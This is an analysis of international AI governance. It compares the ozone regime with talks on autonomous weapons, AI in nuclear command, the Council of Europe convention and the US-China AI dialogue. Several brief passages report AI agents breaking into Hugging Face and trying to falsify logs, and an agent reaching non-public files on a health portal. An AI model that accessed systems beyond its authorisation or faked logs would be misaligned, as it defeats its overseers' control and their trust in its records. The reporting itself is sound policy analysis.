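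A gap in the protocol's rules may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol exempts feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6% and estimates that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In November 2025, members postponed a decision on the exemption, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks.

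### Why joining paid

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett asks why countries joined. A country that stays out of an environmental treaty still enjoys the cleaner air that members pay for. No world government can force it to join, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by leaving or staying out. Barrett shows that treaties which rely only on members' environmental gains usually attract few members or achieve little. He argues that the trade ban changed this for ozone by making it costly to stay out once most trading partners had joined.

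Suppose there are 101 identical countries. Giving up the chemicals costs a country 10 and, by improving the ozone layer, benefits every country, including itself, by 2. If all of them give up the chemicals, each gains 101 × 2 − 10 = 192. But a country deciding on its own compares a cost of 10 with a benefit of 2, whatever the others do, so no country gives them up.

Now add a trade ban that costs a country 0.2 for every partner on the other side of it. If k of the other 100 countries have joined, a country that joins pays a net 8 for its own cut and loses trade with the 100 − k outsiders. If it stays out, it loses trade with the k members. Joining therefore changes its payoff by

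−8 − 0.2(100 − k) + 0.2k = 0.4k − 28.

| Other countries that have joined (k) | Change in payoff from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | −28 |
| 50 | −8 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 90 | +8 |
| 100 | +12 |

A country is better off joining once more than 70 others have joined. Below that number members want to leave, and above it outsiders want to join, so the treaty ends up with every country or none. The punishment also takes effect immediately, whereas restraint in a repeated game depends on later rounds.

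No state wants to join first, because it would lose 28. Barrett's solution is a minimum participation clause. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause and could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. If the treaty in the example takes effect only when the 72nd state ratifies it, states lose nothing by ratifying early. Once it takes effect, each member has 71 fellow members and is slightly better off inside the treaty than outside.

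A trade ban, like retaliation under GATT, also hurts the countries that impose it, but Barrett argues that the threat to impose one was credible because of leakage. If members cut production while outsiders kept selling, factories would move to the outsiders and undo the environmental gain, so members had a reason of their own to close their markets.

The theory fits the near-universal membership well, but the evidence for it is indirect. So many countries joined that members hardly had to use the trade ban. China and India, the two largest countries that might have stayed out, joined only after being offered money. Barrett accepts that both the payments and the trade threat mattered, and no one can tell from the history how much each contributed.

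### The CFC-11 that came back

With small exemptions, every member was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes higher than the average of the previous decade, an increase of roughly 25%.

They worked this out from air samples taken at remote stations. The method resembles the IAEA's material accountancy, applied to the whole atmosphere:

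emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed naturally.

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and about one-fiftieth of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, 60,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Some of that comes from old refrigerators and foam, which leak for decades, but those leaks should slowly shrink, so a rise in emissions was a sign of new production. The concentration was also growing in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and air reaching Hawaii carried the extra CFC-11 together with other gases from eastern Asia.

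That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly 40 to 60% of the global increase, to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. No one could locate the source of the rest because too few stations covered other parts of the world.

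Outside measurements exposed the breach, but stopping it required the Chinese state to use its power over its own companies. China inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–18 average. China faced no trade ban or other penalty. The culprits appear to have been small firms breaking Chinese law, so the government could end the breach without giving up any policy of its own.

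A similar discrepancy has lasted much longer. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Reported emissions dropped sharply around 2014, but air measurements showed no such drop. Eastern and northern China may account for 20 to 50% of the difference, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the members only encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They also failed to agree on new regional monitoring stations. Destroying HFC-23 costs a factory money and gives it nothing to sell, and detecting the gas has not settled who must pay.

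### What helped, and how AI compares

CFCs were easier to control because few companies produced them. Similarly, a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, using chips from an even more concentrated supply chain. The resemblance weakens after training, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them at almost no cost.

Substitutes mattered at least as much. Some were not ready in 1987, but once governments had set a schedule for cuts, chemical companies knew they would have a market and resumed developing them. Electronics firms found that they could clean many circuits with water, or skip the cleaning. Some of the replacements were HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment now commits members to cut HFCs by 80% by 2047.

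Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. Narrower systems can do some of the same jobs, but customers and armed forces want the capability that a treaty would limit. Finke likens AI limits to environmental rules because both mean forgoing economic benefits, but assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting rise in economic growth. Giving up CFCs cost far less than forgoing that growth would. Finke also notes that the ozone treaties contain no criteria for ending their limits. This has done little harm because few people want CFCs back, but members of an AI treaty would want to know when its limits could end.

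The United States had a strong case for cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. In a 1988 analysis that Barrett reproduces, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States made the cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on future lives, but no reasonable change to that value would have reversed the conclusion. The United States therefore faced no prisoners' dilemma. By contrast, stopping AI development alone would protect the United States from accidents in its own laboratories, but not from a system built in China, and it would give up the American lead.

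Scientists could also check compliance with the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals without entering a factory. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, air samples provide q while exposing almost no military secrets. Training an AI model releases no gas that would let a foreign government detect what the computers are doing. Even for CFC-11, about six years passed between the rise in emissions and the publication of the finding. Members could tolerate this delay because using CFC-11 illegally to make foam gave nobody power over them and the extra damage to the ozone layer was modest. Six years would be far too long if one country's secret AI project might give it a decisive military advantage.

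A trade ban might carry over to AI better. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips or computing services to outsiders, and the threat would be credible if members feared that development would otherwise move abroad. They could not ban goods designed with forbidden AI, for the same reason that the ozone treaty's members gave up on banning circuit boards. The ban would also work only if both leading powers joined the treaty. In the example above, if 31 countries stayed out together, each of the 70 remaining members would do better by leaving.

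## Talks on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but still have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although most of them want one. Decisions in these talks require consensus, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a vote.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

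### The consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2013 they agreed to examine autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts then took over.

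Fortune (2021) reported that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel opposed any binding limits at a review conference in December 2021, and that members agreed only to keep talking. Two years later, members gave the expert group the narrower task of writing the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group had three years, with ten days of meetings in each.

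The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including one on procedure. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if members restricted the role of observers, so the annual meeting was held informally, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Russia set similar conditions in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records Russia's demand that campaign groups make no accusations against member states.

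In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call the CCW "an extremely weak body" because its consensus rule means that agreements contain only what every state will accept. Defenders of the rule answer that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate argued in September 2026 that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

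### A ban for some weapons and rules for the rest

Most members favour a treaty in two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. The second would permit other autonomous weapons on conditions, mainly that people keep enough control over them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the ban to cover all autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people.

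Under the expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. They could keep a minimum number of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, the first time its members had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the agreed description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its owner promised never to switch that mode on. A weapon also counts if its users name only a class of targets, such as tanks, and let the machine choose among them.

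According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the agreed text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention ethics, the design and development of the weapons, or the need for them to behave predictably and traceably. The remaining ban adds little, because existing law already forbids using these weapons in attacks they could not carry out lawfully.

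A week later, members said what they wanted to happen next. The positions below come from the United Nations transcript of that discussion, except Turkey's, which its delegate stated at the end of the expert talks.

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new limits. Each state should decide how people control its weapons |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
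| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate acceptable to everyone |
| India | More discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| Turkey | No binding treaty and no duty to share source code |
| France | Negotiations if possible, but willing to accept less |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | Negotiations on an instrument, preferably a binding one |

### Geneva, November 2026

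By the time the review conference opened on 16 November, 70 CCW members, a majority, had called for negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed a similar call in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) noted that 164 had supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. The majority was already very large in 2023, and three years of campaigning had not persuaded the states that mattered most.

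Seven countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words.

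Early on 21 November members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group may recommend that it become a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that it will. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". It goes further than the 2023 mandate, which let the group write only elements of an instrument. But in 2028 the members will again decide by consensus, so any member can still block a binding text.

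### The ban on blinding lasers

The same consensus rule did not prevent a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Weapons that could permanently blind soldiers were then close to being feasible, and CCW members adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to do so before any army had fielded one. Many armed forces could have built such weapons since, and none has put them into service, though the CCW has no inspectors to check.

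Scharre and Lamberth explain such outcomes by two conditions, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people think it is. A government may want to keep a weapon and still want its enemies to give it up. Feasibility depends on whether the rule draws a clear line, whether armed forces can obey it in war, whether states can check that others obey it, and how many states have to take part. Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to do best where both conditions are high, and consider military value the most important factor in desirability.

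| Test | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest, because lasers that dazzle temporarily stayed legal | High, and armies already use partly autonomous weapons |
| Perceived horribleness | Permanent blindness seemed especially cruel | Disputed, since Russia says such weapons can reduce harm |
| Clear line | Yes | Partly, because members disagree on how much human control is enough |
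| Ability to obey | Easy, by not building the weapon | Harder, because commanders would have to apply conditions in battle |
| Ability to check | No inspections, but victims would have eye injuries | Poor, because the decisive part is software |
| States needed | Many had the technology, but none depended on it | Many, because much of the technology is civilian |

Lasers therefore passed nearly every test, while autonomous weapons do badly on most of them. The laser ban also required armies to give up very little, because it covers only weapons designed to blind and let them keep lasers for other purposes. Scharre and Lamberth recommend this kind of rule for new technologies, because a weapon's purpose changes less than its technical details. The 2026 description of autonomous weapons is instead based on what a weapon can do. This closes a loophole, since under a rule based on purpose a government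 could always claim that it had designed a drone for human control, but it also brings many more weapons that are useful to armies under the rules.

The historical record is discouraging for the second half of the two-part approach, because total bans on weapons have lasted better than rules that allow their use in some circumstances. The CCW's own rules on mines and incendiary weapons were meant to keep them away from civilians, but Scharre and Lamberth call the results a "miserable failure".

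### AI in nuclear command

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so limits on AI in nuclear command need far fewer participants than limits on autonomous weapons. They are much harder to check, though, because a foreign government may see a drone attack but cannot watch the software that sorts warnings or suggests responses inside another country's command centre.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. The legally non-binding resolution called for human control over such systems. About 115 states supported it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The United States had promised in 2022, jointly with Britain and France, to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it was probably not rejecting that principle.

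Kimball sees growing agreement that machines must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but calls this principle insufficient. A president could personally approve every launch and still rely on a machine's assessment of the attack and the responses it lists. People under stress tend to trust such advice, and faster warfare leaves them less time to question it. Kimball proposes technical barriers against escalation by machines, regular reports from military officials and independent audits. Nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on how each would apply the principle, although Trump and Xi have reached an understanding on human control of military decisions.

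The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons issued a statement in early December 2026. No nuclear-armed state belongs to the treaty, so the statement creates no duty for those states.

A government has reason to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys its own country. It might keep them in charge even if its rivals did not, much as the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs alone. That reason weakens if the government believes AI lets a rival decide faster, and neither government can check what the other has installed.

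### Hard to inspect, or too useful to give up

The deadlock over autonomous weapons may exist because nobody can inspect a weapon for autonomy, or because the states with the most advanced weapons want to keep them.

The difficulty of inspection may be to blame, because a "smart" missile can look exactly like an ordinary one. Inspectors could examine its software, but after they left, the owner could install another version across a whole fleet much faster than anyone could build missiles. Inspections would also risk exposing military secrets, as they do for other weapons. Even an attack may not reveal a breach, because public information often does not show how far people were involved. A government that wanted limits could therefore refuse them for fear that its rivals would cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests and warheads out of their early agreements for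 a similar reason.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest ways to make limits easier to check. States could regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how unmanned ships act near foreign vessels. They could also ban all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not, which would remove the need to examine software. But armed forces would then have to give up far more than autonomy, and more generally, limits that are easier to check may require giving up more military value.

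The best evidence for the other explanation is which states opposed binding rules and what they said. The United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed them, are major arms producers. Russia told the other members in September that it saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and no convincing argument for new restrictions. Neither Russia nor the United States mentioned inspection as an obstacle in its statement on future work. Many drones in the war in Ukraine already use AI to take control for the last 500 metres of their approach, according to Mother Jones. This helps because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

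Governments have often made arms agreements without provisions for inspection. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They blame a lack of political will for the resistance to rules on autonomous weapons. Their count does not show how many of those agreements restrained anyone, and some may have banned things that no government wanted.

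Ukraine depends heavily on drones, yet it was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). This is some evidence against the claim that users of autonomous weapons will always resist limits, though perhaps Ukraine expected the rules to permit the drones it uses, or expected Russia to block the protocol anyway.

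The two-state example used earlier shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a state has one chance in twenty each year of noticing a breach. The other then keeps the limit only if its δ is at least 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Better monitoring would lower that threshold. Now suppose that monitoring is perfect, but that both states value the weapon so highly that they gain nothing from giving it up together. R, the payoff from mutual restraint, falls from 3 to 2, the same as P, the payoff when both have the weapon. The threshold becomes

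(T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1.

Since δ is always below 1, no government would keep the limit, and inspectors could do nothing about it.

Military value seems to explain what happened in November better than the inspection problem does. Members were deciding whether to negotiate a binding text, and the CCW had already produced a ban without inspections in 1995. The inspection problem would matter more if the main powers accepted limits and then had to trust each other to keep them. It already matters more for nuclear command, where rivals cannot observe even how the system behaves.

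Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as others did over landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2007. Wan and colleagues recommend the cluster munitions talks as a model because participants set a deadline and allowed voting. More than 100 states joined each resulting treaty, and under the landmine treaty, members have destroyed over 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty. They did so after Russia invaded Ukraine, not because mines had become harder to find or count.

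## What governments have agreed about AI so far

The Geneva talks deal only with weapons. Governments have also made agreements about AI more generally, but as of early December 2026, none of these limits how capable an AI model people may build. One is a treaty on human rights that has not yet taken effect. The others are political promises to study the evidence, hold talks, warn each other of accidents and keep people involved in military decisions.

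| Arrangement | Legal force | Who takes part | What it asks of governments | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | 20 states and the EU have signed, and only the EU has ratified | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties' own reports and national oversight bodies |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | All UN members | Consider the evidence and talk | None |
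| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political promise | Two states | Discuss risks and report serious incidents | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding | Spoken promise | Two states | Keep people involved in military decisions | None announced |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The members negotiated it for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries outside Europe may join.

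According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. Parties must prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, set rules on transparency and oversight, and provide legal remedies. Their measures should depend on how severe and likely the harm is, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. This gives each government wide discretion over any particular system.

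Article 3 of the convention excludes much of what worries people about advanced AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Research and development on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, which it had already passed in 2024, so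 ratification probably changed little in what the EU does, a situation close to what Keohane calls harmony.

A party could probably keep every promise in the convention while a company on its territory trained a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The checks are also light, because parties report to a conference of all the parties and must have national bodies that oversee compliance, but there are no international inspectors.

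By late October 2026 the signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a Council member, so the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications, including three from members. Even if all four had arrived in the last week of October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. Until the treaty takes effect, the signatories have only the weaker duty not to defeat its object and purpose, and the United States could end even that duty for itself by making clear that it will not join.

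### Evidence and discussion at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, assess the risks and benefits of AI each year but do not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Dialogue is a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss such policies. It next meets in May 2027, and the General Assembly plans an informal session on 15 December 2026 to build support for it, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

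Neither body can impose duties, but both could still help in the way Keohane describes, by giving all governments roughly the same facts. The panel has called the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI. The ozone regime also began with a convention that provided for research but set no limits, and limits followed two years later. But ozone scientists could take their own air samples, whereas outsiders learn about most AI tests only if the company running them discloses the results.

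In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), but he can't compel them to do so.

On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore. They want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to check the results. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The United States and China, where most frontier developers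 are based, did not sign.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. He said distrust between countries was the obstacle and suggested starting with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. They argue that countries without large AI laboratories should have a say because those countries' governments are also building AI into public services.

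A convention of this kind would still have to settle whether one country must accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether an international body could enforce anything itself. The IAEA comparison offers limited encouragement, because the IAEA can report a breach, but the great powers could not agree on how to respond in the cases of North Korea and Iran.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

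American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for their governments' first official dialogue on AI and made little progress. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The analysis recommends that Washington keep refusing any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments. Doing so would give up the kind of bargain across issues that Keohane expects regimes to make easier, but it would also avoid strengthening a rival in return for promises Washington might be unable to check.

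Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models from non-state actors (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). At the Washington summit that followed, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

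Neither arrangement is a treaty. Each government published its own summary, and they did not settle on a name. The White House announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses the term for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed human abilities. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*), but it still calls the talks an AI dialogue.

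Bessent set out the American aims in New York on 10 November. He wanted the two governments to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of the technology. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that he had earlier mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both governments would like to avoid these dangers, and neither would have to fall behind the other to do so.

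China's official summary contained no such list. The fullest Chinese account of the agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, which cited people involved in the negotiations. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. These rules would make the channel more demanding than anything Bessent described in public.

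The next session was due by the end of November, and United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November. Neither side had clearly confirmed by early December that the meeting took place, and it may have been postponed or held without publicity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

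### When to send an alert, and whether to believe it

In mid-November the United States and China had still not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Experts who spoke to VOA, an American government-funded broadcaster, suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian health statistics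 portal, but a government review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required an alert, but Chan's probably would not.

Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and technical staff to assess those reports. California imposes binding duties on AI developers, but the US federal process for handling risky models is voluntary. Washington can still act forcefully when it chooses to. In June it ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreigners' access to two of them. Anthropic switched both off for everyone for 18 days because it could not check users' nationality.

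Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Even a prompt alert that it was an accident may not reassure the other side, because a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to send the same message. Keohane makes the same point about promises in general.

Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose too that Washington would always send an alert after a real accident. If it would also always send one after a deliberate attack, the alert tells Beijing nothing and the chance stays at 30%. If it would send a false alert only half the time, the chance falls to

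(0.3 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 18%.

If the alert includes computer logs that a guilty government could fake convincingly only one time in ten, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 4%.

The channel would therefore work much better if the two governments exchanged evidence, such as logs, as well as messages. But logs could reveal how a model works or how it got past the other side's defences. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms inspections, and Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Even an honest government may send false logs, because AI agents could have falsified them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do.

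An incident channel is still easier to agree on than a limit, because neither side has to give up a capability and a government whose AI agent has escaped has its own reason to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But that government also has reasons to stay silent, especially if the incident is embarrassing and the other side has not yet noticed it.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the promise in two ways. The broader version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower was that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

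The broad version could require a person to approve each drone strike, while the narrow version might let a general approve an offensive once and leave thousands of strikes to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American government has not explained which version it meant or how much human involvement is enough.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI. China's account mentioned preventing security risks from AI and keeping it under human control, but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, so it does not apply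 to this promise. Some oral agreements can bind states under other rules of international law, but nothing suggests that either president intended this one to.

Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described covers many more operations, including ones where speed is useful and a mistake would not threaten national survival, so governments will find it harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, the American defence department announced plans in September for an autonomous warfare command.

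Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the race for better AI and said the United States had to stay ahead in that race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. On 1 December, the Chinese commerce ministry called such measures an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

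### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development for the sake of safety. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he later described a "speed limit" on AI progress as a long-term goal for the United States and China, and said it would probably be very difficult. Amodei thinks a global slowdown requires Chinese cooperation, but he also wants the United States to hold China back by restricting its access to chips. These aims are compatible because American companies with a longer lead could slow down without China overtaking them. But China would have to accept a limit from a country openly trying to keep it behind.

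China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and restricts access to its products in China, so Chinese officials had some reason to doubt that safety was its only concern.

David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, said that China had "already rejected" slowing the most advanced forms of AI. Public Chinese statements are less definite. They reject Amodei's terms, but Yuyuan Tantian posted before the Washington summit that substantive talks would depend on the United States first showing that safety rules bind its own companies. That condition could be an excuse for refusing, but Washington could test it. Some influential Chinese figures want more cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former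 ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was a growing need for it.

China says it wants to govern AI mainly through the UN, while also holding talks with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Neither its stated position nor the new organization commits China to slowing AI development.

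Sacks also argued that nobody could verify a Chinese commitment on AI, unlike Soviet commitments in the Cold War. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. The Cold War record only partly supports the contrast. The superpowers did not trust each other either, and they could verify some limits long before they could verify others. Whether AI commitments are harder to verify depends on whether outsiders can monitor the chips and data centres used for training.

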